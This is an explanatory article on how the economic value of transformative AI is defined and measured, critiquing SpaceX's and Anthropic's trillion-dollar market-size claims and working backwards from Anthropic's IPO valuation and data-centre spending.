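# The economic value of transformative AI, and how developers' strategies shape what gets built

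## What does it mean to put a value on transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when AI will have that effect, or whether it will, but companies, economists and investors already estimate its value, and their estimates differ widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over a decade. SpaceX has put its possible market at $28.5 trillion a year, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was preparing to tell investors that its own exceeds $30 trillion (Nolan, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*, 2026). Some of this spread reflects disagreement about what AI will do, but a good part of it arises because people measure different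 things and call them all "value".

### Transformative AI and superintelligence

The term "transformative AI" comes from grantmaking. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American funder, defined the kind of AI its grants were meant to prepare for as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That is a very high bar, since living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, according to NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Open Philanthropy later complained that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it, perhaps because so many speakers were already promising a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how consulting firms were likewise using "transform" for far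 smaller effects.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI by its effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. According to the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the definition requires AI to raise TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average. If TFP normally grows 1% a year (a round figure), the threshold is 3% to 5%, and the same workers and machines would double their output in roughly 14 to 23 years instead of 70. *AI and the Economy* (2026) separates two ways in which AI can raise output: by adding to the stock of capital, as extra machines do, or by making all labour and capital more productive. Only the second raises TFP, so a boom that came purely from building more data centres would not meet the TFP definition.

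Other thresholds are stricter. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024), an earlier draft of the same agenda, mentions a threshold of 30% annual output growth, about ten times the industrial-age average. It also mentions a threshold based on the share of human tasks that AI can do, but notes the problem that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes furthest, requiring machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans.

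These definitions describe transformative AI either by its effect on productivity growth or by its abilities, and the choice affects any valuation. AI that multiplies productivity growth is worth an enormous amount by definition, so the only open question is whether anyone will build it. If the definition only lists abilities, the value still has to be worked out. The same economists have used both kinds. For a 2025 conference, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked contributors to assume something like a "country of geniuses in a data center" (*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*), which describes an ability and leaves the economic effect open.

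Superintelligence is defined purely by ability, as AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, uses the word this way in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), for AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. But companies were also using the word in team names and announcements, which Fortune (2025) called "better marketing than science". In September 2026 an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". The order takes its definition from an existing statute, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions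 for goals that humans set, which includes spam filters. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). A sales figure for "superintelligence" could therefore refer to software that offices have used for twenty years, or to AI that exceeds the best humans.

### One job, five amounts of money

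Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year to have its insurance claims processed. An AI system can do the work equally well. The developer spends $5,000 a year on chips and electricity to run it, and charges the firm $20,000.

The total addressable market, or TAM, is the yearly revenue a seller would have if it won every possible customer. The TAM here is $100,000 if we measure it by the wages that AI could replace. Startups put a TAM in their pitch decks to show venture capital firms how large they might become, and companies about to go public use one to justify a share price that is high relative to their current revenue. A TAM is a ceiling, not a forecast, and wages are an odd way to set it. A developer that won every job at the actual price of $20,000 would collect a fifth of the TAM. To collect all of it, the developer would have to charge as much as the worker it replaced was paid. The wage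 figure can also miss customers, since a small firm that could never afford $100,000 for the work might pay $20,000.

Revenue is what customers pay, which here is $20,000. After the running cost, the developer keeps a margin of $15,000, which has to fund its research and the training of its next model. Shareholders and lenders watch these two figures because their returns depend on them. The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki told Nolan that professional investors treat a huge TAM as a kind of mission statement and build their own cash-flow models from a company's current markets, contracts and planned products.

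Even revenue can be measured in more than one way. AI companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue, usually a month's, scaled up to a year. Scaling up this way means assuming that no customers leave. The research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic had reached a run rate of $80 billion at the end of October 2026. The company's recognised revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, and adding the last quarter of 2025 gives about $35 billion for the twelve months to September. Both numbers can be right, because when a company grows that fast, its latest month's revenue times twelve is more than double its revenue over the past year.

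The buyer, meanwhile, saves $80,000. The firm would pay up to $100,000 for the AI, since it could always employ a person at that price, but it pays $20,000. Economists call this saving consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. How much of it reaches ordinary people as lower prices depends on how much competition the firm faces. Consumer surplus matters to anyone who wants to know whether people are better off, and not just whether a company is. After listing dozens of indicators, from energy use to share prices, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that social welfare is the final objective and the indicators are only signs of it.

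But cost savings are not equivalent to welfare gains, a point that the review *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes to the economist Daron Acemoglu. In the example, the $100,000 saved is income that somebody used to earn.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and governments use it to set budgets, taxes and pension promises. The buyer's $80,000 and the developer's $15,000 add up to $95,000, but GDP may not have risen at all, because the firm processes exactly as many claims as before. One person is now free to do other work, and national output rises only if that person does it. The table shows the change in yearly income, assuming that wages match what people produce and that the $5,000 of chips and electricity would otherwise have served another customer.

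| | Worker finds no job | Worker finds a $60,000 job | Worker finds a $100,000 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | −$100,000 | −$40,000 | $0 |
| Buyer | +$80,000 | +$80,000 | +$80,000 |
| Developer | +$15,000 | +$15,000 | +$15,000 |
| Whole economy | −$5,000 | +$55,000 | +$95,000 |

If the worker finds no other work, the buyer and the developer have taken over the worker's income, and the economy is $5,000 worse off because the chips and electricity could have been used for something else.

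Any estimate of AI's contribution to GDP depends on an assumption, stated or not, about what happens to displaced workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, makes its assumption explicit. In its most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, but GDP is still 32% higher than it would be without AI. The assumption is probably optimistic, because displaced workers who find a job in the model's other group of occupations immediately earn the going wage there, with no penalty for lost skills or seniority. The paper lists this as a simplification.

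GDP also misses some of the value of free digital goods and improvements in quality. Someone who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot but uses a free one gains $360 a year, which GDP doesn't count because no sale takes place. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on these omissions.

The last of the five amounts is present value, which is what a stream of future money is worth today. Because people prefer money now to money later, the calculation shrinks each future year's gain by a discount rate *r*. A gain of *G* at the end of every year, for ever, has a present value of

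*G*/(1+*r*) + *G*/(1+*r*)² + *G*/(1+*r*)³ + … = *G*/*r*.

In the lucky case, where the worker moves to an equally good job, the economy gains $95,000 a year. The present value of that gain is $1.9 million at a discount rate of 5% and $950,000 at 10%, even though the AI is the same. Investors use present value to decide what a share is worth, and it is also useful for judging whether benefits decades away justify a large cost today. It is the easiest of the five measures to misuse, because a figure of $1.9 million can make the same job look nineteen times as valuable as a market size of $100,000 does.

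Present value also shows how much a developer's interest can differ from everyone else's. At a 10% discount rate, a margin of $15,000 a year for ever is worth $150,000. If a rival appears after three years and pushes the price down to $6,000, the developer's margin falls to $1,000 a year and the present value of its profits falls to about $45,000. The present value to the economy stays at $950,000, because the buyer gains what the developer loses.

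### A higher level or a faster rate

Once the AI has taken over the claims work and the worker has settled elsewhere, the economy is $95,000 a year richer. That gain lasts but doesn't grow, which economists call a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate of output, and over long periods it is far larger.

An economy with an output of 100 that grows 2% a year reaches 122 after ten years. If AI gives it a one-time lift of 10%, spread over that decade, it reaches 134. If AI instead raises the growth rate to 3% permanently, it also reaches 134, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from ten years of data. After thirty years, output is 199 with the one-time lift and 243 with the faster growth. After fifty years, the figures are 296 and 438.

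Past technologies have mostly raised the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate, or at least have sped up growth only for a while. Digital technology nearly doubled US productivity growth to 2.5% in the late 1990s, according to a column in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) reports that US productivity growth has alternated between fast and slow periods over the past century. For AI to raise growth permanently, something has to keep improving year after year. The usual candidate is research, but more research doesn't guarantee lasting faster growth. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, a one-time increase in research effort leaves the world with a larger stock of ideas but the same long-run growth rate.

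Mixing up levels and rates can make comparisons misleading. AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% and a scenario of Korinek's in which GDP grows 18%. But the 0.71% is a total over ten years, while the 18% is for a single year. Spread over the decade, Acemoglu's figure is about 0.07% a year, which makes the gap closer to 250-fold, though one number is still productivity and the other GDP.

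### Why the size of the prize matters

A developer has to choose what to build before it knows what the result will earn, so its choice depends on its estimate of the market. Suppose that a million jobs like the claims job exist, that a model able to do them costs $30 billion to develop, and that the developer expects a rival after three years. Its expected profits are worth about $45,000 a job today, or $45 billion in all, so it builds the model. If it believes there are only half a million such jobs, the expected profits fall to about $22 billion and it builds something else. The economy would have gained up to $47.5 billion a year from the model in that case, but most of the gain would have gone to others, not the developer.

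Directed technical change is the economic theory that prices, market sizes and profits decide which technologies people invent. It applies to what kind of AI developers build as well as how much. A tool that made the claims worker 10% more productive would be worth roughly $10,000 a year to the firm, while a system that did the whole job could sell for up to $100,000. Unless the tool is much cheaper to develop or much easier to sell, a developer has good reason to build the system that does the whole job.

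## How do companies arrive at markets of $28 trillion and $30 trillion?

The claims-processing job had an addressable market of $100,000 because the calculation started from a worker's wage. If it had started from the firm's spending on claims software, the same AI would have had a far smaller market. Published market sizes for AI differ largely because they start from different quantities. Market researchers usually project growth from the industry's current sales. A company with a particular product can multiply a number of customers or machines by a price. Anthropic reportedly starts from all the work its models could do.

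### Extending a growth rate

UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, expects the worldwide AI market to grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. MarketsandMarkets, a market research firm, expects growth from $602 billion in 2026 to $3.64 trillion in 2033. Dividing the final size by the first one, and taking the root for the number of years, gives the yearly growth that each forecast implies:

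UNCTAD: (4,800/189)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 38% a year

MarketsandMarkets: (3,640/602)^(1/7) − 1 ≈ 29% a year

If MarketsandMarkets had applied UNCTAD's 38% growth rate to its own starting figure, rather than 29%, it would have forecast $5.8 trillion after seven years, in 2033, instead of $3.64 trillion. The two also disagree about the market's current size, probably because they don't count the same products. On UNCTAD's path, the market would be about $500 billion in 2026, a sixth less than MarketsandMarkets' figure.

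Growth like this can't go on for long. UNCTAD's forecast multiplies the market by 25 in a decade, and a second decade at the same rate would take it to $122 trillion, slightly more than the whole world economy produces today. So the forecaster has to decide when growth will slow, and the data from the fast years are little help with that.

Extrapolating from recent growth can go wrong within a single quarter, as Anthropic's revenue shows. *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $11.6 billion in the second. At the same growth rate, third-quarter revenue would have been about $28 billion. It was actually $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which is still extraordinary growth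 but 40% below the extrapolation. A whole industry's sales are steadier than one company's, but forecasters who extend them also assume that recent growth will continue.

The method at least starts from money that customers have paid. It also produces a forecast of what all sellers together will earn, whereas a total addressable market is the most they could earn. This difference explains part of the gap between UNCTAD's $4.8 trillion and Anthropic's $30 trillion.

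### What is in SpaceX's $28.5 trillion

SpaceX builds rockets, runs the Starlink satellite internet service and develops the Grok AI models. In May 2026 it published its S-1, the prospectus that a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) had already revealed the $28.5 trillion figure in April. The prospectus calls this "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history". Fortune (2026) quotes that phrase and reports the breakdown as $370 billion for space, $1.6 trillion for connectivity and $26.5 trillion, or 93%, for AI. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) takes AI's share as a sign that the company is selling itself to investors as an AI business.

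The prospectus contains the totals and a list of sources but not the working. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, a newsletter analysis, tries to reconstruct the working line by line. Most of the smaller lines seem to be a number of customers multiplied by a price. For Starlink's home broadband, for example, the analysis takes all 1.75 billion households outside China and Russia and charges each of them $42 a month:

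1.75 billion × $42 × 12 ≈ $880 billion a year

SpaceX's figure is $870 billion. The match means little, because SpaceX doesn't disclose the $42 and anybody can reproduce a total by choosing the right price. But the reconstruction does show that reaching the total requires every household to buy satellite broadband, including those in dense cities, where SpaceX warns in the prospectus that fibre may be faster and cheaper. The total is about twice what the research firm Omdia, one of SpaceX's own sources, projects for the world's entire fixed broadband market in 2030.

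Starlink's real customers also show why price and number of customers can't be chosen separately. The service had 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026, who paid an average of $66 a month. The average was $99 in 2023 and fell because Starlink expanded into poorer markets. Most of the remaining 1.74 billion households are presumably harder to sell to than the first 10 million were.

The AI lines are below. The last column has the comparisons that Cape Fear Advisors offers, mostly from research firms' projections for 2030.

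| AI line | SpaceX's figure | Apparent basis | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | AI chips × hourly rent | $0.4–0.7 trillion of yearly spending |
| Consumer subscriptions | $760 billion | People × monthly price | $40–75 billion |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | Existing worldwide spending | Google and Meta now earn about $420 billion |
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion | Size of the digital economy | $1.1–1.4 trillion for enterprise software |

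In the reconstruction, 5.5 billion people, or everyone over the age of ten outside China and Russia, each pay nearly $12 a month for consumer subscriptions. Grok's AI features had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, and only a small fraction of them paid. The advertising figure is close to what advertisers already spend, but most of that money goes to Google, Meta and Amazon. X, the social network that SpaceX owns, is a very small competitor.

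If we replace the infrastructure, subscription and enterprise lines with the comparison figures and leave advertising unchanged, SpaceX's $26.5 trillion AI market shrinks to between $2.1 trillion and $2.8 trillion. The comparison figures don't support a total near $26.5 trillion, but the lower range shouldn't be taken as the true size either. Research firms' forecasts are often extrapolations of the sort described above, and some already look low. For example, Rijo puts the computing that Anthropic has committed to buy at $895.4 billion. Even spread over a decade, that is about $90 billion a year from one customer, while the lower projections put the entire global market at $400 billion to $500 billion.

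### Rebuilding the infrastructure line

The $2.4 trillion for infrastructure is the most interesting line to rebuild, because each input is something that we can measure or argue about. In the risk factors, the part of a prospectus that warns investors what could go wrong, SpaceX explains that it combined outside projections of data-centre demand, including RAND's, with its own assumptions about how much of the capacity AI would use, at what power, utilisation and price. RAND is an American research institute. Cape Fear Advisors fills in the numbers as follows:

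1. RAND's projection for data-centre demand in 2030 is about 235 gigawatts, by the newsletter's reading. If AI takes 70% of it, that leaves 164.5 gigawatts.
2. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, needs about 1.3 kilowatts with cooling and other overheads. So 164.5 gigawatts can power about 126.5 million chips.
3. A chip that is busy 80% of the time works 7,008 hours a year. At $3.33 an hour, the median rent in 2025, it brings in about $23,300.
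4. 126.5 million chips at $23,300 each make $2.95 trillion a year.

This is $550 billion more than the figure in the prospectus. Either a rent of $2.71 or a utilisation of 65% would close the gap. SpaceX may instead have subtracted about a fifth for China and Russia, which it says it excludes from its worldwide estimates. Its calculation isn't public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether any of these explanations is right.

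The assumed rent matters more than any of this. Renting an H100 cost about $8 an hour in early 2023 and $3.33 in late 2025, a fall documented in a report that SpaceX itself cites. The reconstruction applies the 2025 price to the number of chips expected in 2030. At $1.75 an hour, which Cape Fear Advisors considers a reasonable guess for 2030, the steps above give $1.55 trillion. (The newsletter's own answer is $1.24 trillion, which doesn't follow from its inputs but is close to what we get by scaling down SpaceX's $2.4 trillion in proportion to the price.) With either figure, the choice of rent changes the estimate by around a trillion dollars. Assuming a constant rent is odd, because we would expect a huge increase in the supply of chips to make them cheaper.

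### Where the $22.7 trillion comes from

Enterprise applications make up $22.7 trillion of SpaceX's market, or four fifths of the total. The term normally refers to software that businesses buy to run their operations, a market usually estimated at a little over $1 trillion a year. Cape Fear Advisors traces SpaceX's figure to a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that Saudi Arabia and several other countries founded in 2020. The report, which SpaceX lists among its sources, gives the same $22.7 trillion as the size of the worldwide digital economy.

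The digital economy in this sense is all economic activity that relies on digital technology or gains significantly from it. It includes online shopping, card payments, streaming, telecommunications, digital banking and online healthcare, and makes up about a fifth of world output. When somebody buys shoes online, the full price may count toward the total. No seller of AI software could collect that money, however good its product, because most of it pays for the shoes.

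If the newsletter has found the right source, SpaceX's largest line, $22.7 trillion, is a worldwide figure that still includes China and Russia, although SpaceX describes its estimates as excluding them. The total would also count more than $4 trillion twice, because the digital economy already includes telecommunications, data centres and online advertising, which SpaceX lists separately.

There is some double counting even without the enterprise line. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic, and the payments could reach $3.1 billion a month, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Anthropic pays with money from its own customers. If SpaceX won all those customers for Grok, it would gain their subscriptions but lose the rent, since Anthropic would have no use for the chips. SpaceX can't collect all the infrastructure revenue and all the application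 revenue at once, so it couldn't reach $28.5 trillion even in theory.

It also isn't clear which year the total describes. The prospectus states it in the present tense without a date, but Cape Fear Advisors points out that the inputs include chip rents from 2025, a measure of the digital economy for 2026 and power demand for 2030.

SpaceX concedes much of this in general terms. Its risk factors warn that its estimates of market opportunity "may prove to be inaccurate", and elsewhere it cautions readers not to give undue weight to market data based on its management's estimates. These warnings are standard and don't identify which market estimate is weak. The company's three divisions had a combined revenue of about $18.7 billion in 2025, of which AI brought in $3.2 billion and enterprise applications practically nothing. Winning 0.1% of the enterprise applications market would bring in $22.7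 billion, more than the company's total revenue that year.

### Anthropic's $30 trillion

The figure of more than $30 trillion comes from a Wall Street Journal report of August 2026 on what Anthropic was likely to tell investors. Dina points out in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (2026) that it is larger than SpaceX's figure. Nolan explains that Anthropic reportedly started from the full scope of work that AI models could do, rather than from software, cloud computing or AI subscriptions.

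A calculation like this would normally go occupation by occupation. Suppose that ten million accountants earn $50,000 a year each, and that AI could do 60% of their work. Accounting then adds $300 billion to the market. Employment and pay are in official statistics, but the 60% is a judgement. Somebody who thought AI could do only 30% would get $150 billion, and somebody who was counting on next year's models might say 90% and get $450 billion. A company can therefore add trillions of dollars to its estimate of the market by becoming more optimistic about its models, even if sales haven't changed.

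Nolan's account of the $30 trillion doesn't specify occupations, countries or a year. World output is about $120 trillion. If workers receive roughly half of that, the world's wage bill is about $60 trillion, twice Nolan's figure. US wages alone couldn't add up to $30 trillion, since they are only part of the country's $32.5 trillion GDP. So the figure either assumes that AI can take on about half of the world's work by value, or counts more than wages.

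Most of SpaceX's $28.5 trillion seems to measure the digital economy, while Anthropic's $30 trillion reportedly measures human work. The two totals are close by coincidence, so their similarity doesn't make either of them more credible.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26, two months after the Journal's report, and Anthropic amended it within days to add third-quarter results. The newspaper, not the prospectus, is still the right source to cite for the $30 trillion. Early accounts of the filing by Fried and Almazora focus on revenue, customers and computing costs, and none of the ten main takeaways in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) is a market size. The filing is long and may still contain the number, but these accounts neither confirm it nor explain how it was calculated.

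Anthropic's plans don't depend on it either. The company reportedly hopes for close to $200 billion of annual sales by the end of the decade, which is less than 1% of $30 trillion. Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* also notes that the revenue plan needs nothing close to the full amount, and treats the $30 trillion figure as the story needed to justify valuing the company at around $2 trillion.

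### Software budgets or payrolls

There is a serious argument for counting wages. Older business software made workers more productive but rarely replaced them, so companies paid for it from their budgets for tools. A model that drafts a contract or writes a program from start to finish delivers finished work. Brunicki, the venture capitalist, told Nolan that the market for such a product is "essentially the labor market for that work output". A buyer would compare the price with what it pays people to do the work, and payrolls are much larger than software budgets.

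The technology analyst Ben Bajarin, whom Fried quotes, counts 300 million businesses outside China that together spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. That is about $5,000 per business, much less than the pay of one full-time employee in a rich country. If AI can do a large part of an employee's job, there is no good reason to think spending will stop at the old software budget. Anthropic's larger customers don't seem to be near any limit. About half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and those payments made up less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter of 2026.

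That last figure shows how much room there is, but not that the money will come from payrolls. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the amount of text its models process. This fits the argument better than a fixed fee per employee would, because revenue depends on how much work the AI does, but the price still isn't tied to anyone's salary. Anthropic could also reach its reported target of $200 billion in annual sales without affecting wages, since that is only about 13% of what businesses already spend on enterprise software. Sales figures could confirm the argument only if we also saw customers cutting their payrolls on a large scale to pay for AI.

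The more basic difficulty is that a developer may earn much less than the wages its AI replaces. In the claims-processing example, the developer charged only a fifth of the wage. Brunicki himself adds that customers may move to specialised models built on cheap open-source systems. That competition would let buyers keep much of the $30 trillion.

Fred Hickey, who edits the investment newsletter The High-Tech Strategist, called the number nonsense because US GDP is only $32.5 trillion. His argument isn't quite right, because Anthropic sells worldwide and a global market can be as large as one country's economy. World output is a fairer comparison, but the market still looks very large beside it. A company that captured the whole market would have revenue equal to a quarter of everything the world produces.

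Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, has a more general objection to what he and Bradford Cornell call the "big market delusion". When a new market looks enormous, investors price each company in it as though it will be one of the winners. Each price may be defensible on its own, but together they require more revenue than the market can provide. SpaceX and Anthropic, for example, want to sell AI to the same businesses, and their two AI markets add up to $56.5 trillion, or nearly half of world output. Damodaran prefers to start with a company's share price and work out the revenue that would justify it.

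Professional investors mostly know all this. Brunicki worries about individuals who buy shares without building their own financial model and are more likely to take a headline number at face value.

### What happened to Uber's $6 trillion

Uber made a similar claim when it went public in 2019. It estimated its market at about $6 trillion by putting a value on all the miles people travel worldwide by private car and public transport. Some analysts dismissed the figure as aggressive marketing.

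Uber's revenue then roughly tripled in five years, to about $44 billion in 2024, or 0.7% of $6 trillion. Revenue slightly understates Uber's share, because it leaves out much of what passengers pay to drivers, and the $6 trillion was meant to cover the full cost of travel. But Uber's gross bookings, the total that customers paid through the app, were about $163 billion in 2024, which is still under 3%. That total also includes food delivery and freight, which aren't passenger travel. Uber became large and profitable, but the $6 trillion figure would not have helped anyone predict its size.

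Cautious estimates of market size can also be wrong. In 2014, when private investors valued Uber at $17 billion, Damodaran argued it was worth only about $6 billion. He assumed Uber was competing for the world's taxi and car-service business, which he put at $100 billion a year. Bill Gurley, one of Uber's investors, replied that a cheaper and more convenient service would attract people who hardly ever took taxis. Gurley was right, and Uber's bookings alone eventually passed the $100 billion that Damodaran had estimated for the entire industry. Damodaran had measured a new product by the industry it would replace, and anyone who limits AI's market to today's software budgets risks making the same mistake.

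Uber is only one example, and its costs were different: it had to pay drivers for every additional ride, while AI developers have to pay for chips. Still, the same 0.7% of Anthropic's $30 trillion market estimate would be about $220 billion a year, close to the $200 billion the company reportedly hopes for.

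## What do share prices and spending on data centres imply about future revenue?

An ordinary valuation uses a forecast of a company's profits to estimate what its shares should cost. Damodaran's reverse valuation starts with the share price and calculates how much revenue the company must earn for someone who buys at that price to get a decent return. That figure isn't a forecast, because the price may be wrong. The same reasoning gives the revenue that data centre owners need to get back what they spent on building them.

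### Working backwards from Anthropic's share price

In August 2026 Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, and the rumoured price valued the company at $2 trillion. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Damodaran assumed that investors want a return of 10% a year and that Anthropic will keep 30% of its revenue as profit after tax. If the AI market takes ten years to mature, he calculated, the company will then need revenue of close to $1.2 trillion a year. The arithmetic goes like this:

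1. Investors who want 10% a year on $2 trillion need the company to be worth $2 trillion × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ $5.2 trillion after ten years.
2. Revenue of $1.2 trillion at a 30% margin gives a yearly profit of $360 billion.
3. $5.2 trillion divided by $360 billion is about 14, so the company would then sell at about 14 times its profit.

Fourteen is a sensible multiple of yearly profit for a mature company. At a return *r*, a yearly gain *G* that grows at a rate *g* has a present value of *G*/(*r* − *g*) instead of *G*/*r*. With a 10% return and 3% growth, each dollar of yearly profit is worth 1/0.07, or about $14. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic pays no dividends in the meantime and doesn't sell many new shares to pay for computing, which would dilute the original investors' stake.

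If the market takes fifteen years to mature, Damodaran's revenue estimate rises to almost $2 trillion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made $132 billion of profit on $403 billion of revenue in its last financial year (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*). Anthropic would need three times that revenue within a decade. That is 4% of the $30 trillion market that Nolan described, so the share price seems modest if that market figure is realistic.

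The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one of them at a time and keeps the ten-year wait.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed |
|---|---|
| None | $1.2 trillion |
| After-tax margin of 20%, not 30% | $1.8 trillion |
| Required return of 12%, not 10% | $1.9 trillion |
| Mature company sells at 25 times profit, not 14 | $0.7 trillion |
| Company starts at $1.5 trillion, not $2 trillion | $0.9 trillion |

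The required return matters so much because it affects both the value the company must reach and the value of each dollar of its eventual profit. At 12%, the company has to grow to a value of $6.2 trillion instead of $5.2 trillion, and each dollar of profit is worth only about $11.

The last row turned out to be the relevant one. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on November 18, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Trading opened the next morning at $111.50, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). By the end of the day the price had fallen to just over $97, or roughly $1.75 trillion for the company (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). On Damodaran's assumptions, the revenue that Anthropic needs in 2036 rose from $0.9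 trillion to $1.2 trillion and then fell to about $1.05 trillion, all within a day. Investors probably didn't learn enough about 2036 in that time to justify such large changes.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares, about 5% of the total that a $1.5 trillion value implies. A small group of enthusiastic buyers can set the price when so few shares are for sale.

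Gerut reports a test that looks much easier to pass. The average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, sells at 25 times its expected profit and 34 times its past profit. At those multiples, a $2 trillion company needs yearly profits of $59 billion to $79 billion, not $360 billion. The requirements differ because of timing. If Anthropic earned about $80 billion today, its current price would be justified. Since it doesn't, investors have to wait ten years, which multiplies the required profit by 2.6. By then the company will probably be growing slowly and sell at 14 times profit instead of 25, which multiplies the required profit by another 1.8, bringing it to about $360 billion.

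Critics and supporters of the valuation can agree on this arithmetic. *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the research firm New Constructs used that phrase for Anthropic and suggested a value of $144 billion. New Constructs argued that a $2 trillion price requires twice the profits of the chipmaker Nvidia by 2035. If that means twice the $120 billion that Nvidia earned in its last full financial year, Anthropic would need $240 billion, which is less than Damodaran's figure. New Constructs doesn't believe that Anthropic will earn that much.

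After Anthropic published its prospectus, Damodaran used a forecast of its revenue to value the company in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026). The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), gives his result as $1.48 trillion, based on revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036. His best case for that year was revenue of $1.5 trillion and his worst was $200 billion. With the margin and multiple from August, those cases would justify prices today of about $2.5 trillion and $330 billion respectively. The IPO price three weeks later was almost exactly his central estimate, but his range is so wide that the match is weak evidence that either is right.

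In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), the finance professor Ludovic Phalippou rejects such valuations altogether, arguing that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics and that nobody can know them for a company whose main product didn't exist in its current form a few years ago. This is a good objection to a forward valuation, which requires a specific number for 2036. It is a weaker objection to a reverse valuation, which is only meant to show what the buyers are relying on, although the margin and the multiple are still guesses.

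A share price averages over good and bad outcomes, so $1.2 trillion may not be the revenue investors think most likely. Suppose they give Anthropic a one-in-four chance of success and think it will otherwise be worthless. A price of $2 trillion would then require $4.8 trillion of revenue if it succeeds, even though the most likely revenue is zero. Investors may also have no view about 2036. Damodaran argued before the IPO that the market would price Anthropic and OpenAI on measures such as their run rates rather than the profits they might eventually make.

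### Working backwards from the cost of data centres

The consulting firm Bain & Company starts from construction instead of share prices. Its study, Quinn (2026), *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, appeared in September 2026, and Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, explains the method. Bain expects yearly spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031, including upgrades to chips and networks that are already in place. It assumes that capital spending will be about 25% of the industry's revenue, as is typical of cloud providers:

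$1.5 trillion / 0.25 = $6 trillion of revenue a year

The revenue AI companies would need depends heavily on the 25% figure. If they could sustain capital spending of 35% of revenue, they would need $4.3 trillion, and at 15% they would need $10 trillion.

Spending on data centres is more certain, at least for the near future. Bain estimates that the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle could reach $780 billion in 2026, nearly five times as much as in 2023. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) puts the build-out at an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than railways, canals, highways, electrification or telecommunications took in their day.

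Bain can account for only part of the $6 trillion. It expects consumer subscriptions and advertising to bring in $200 billion to $400 billion by 2031, and business uses such as software development and customer service to bring in another $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Even the top of both ranges leaves $4.2 trillion unexplained. The firm suggests up to about $200 billion more from chatbots that replace web search, $400 billion from self-driving vehicles and other industrial automation, and $900 billion from robots and simulations if these cut manufacturing and research costs by 10%. That would still leave $2.7 trillion, nearly half of the total, to come from products that nobody sells yet.

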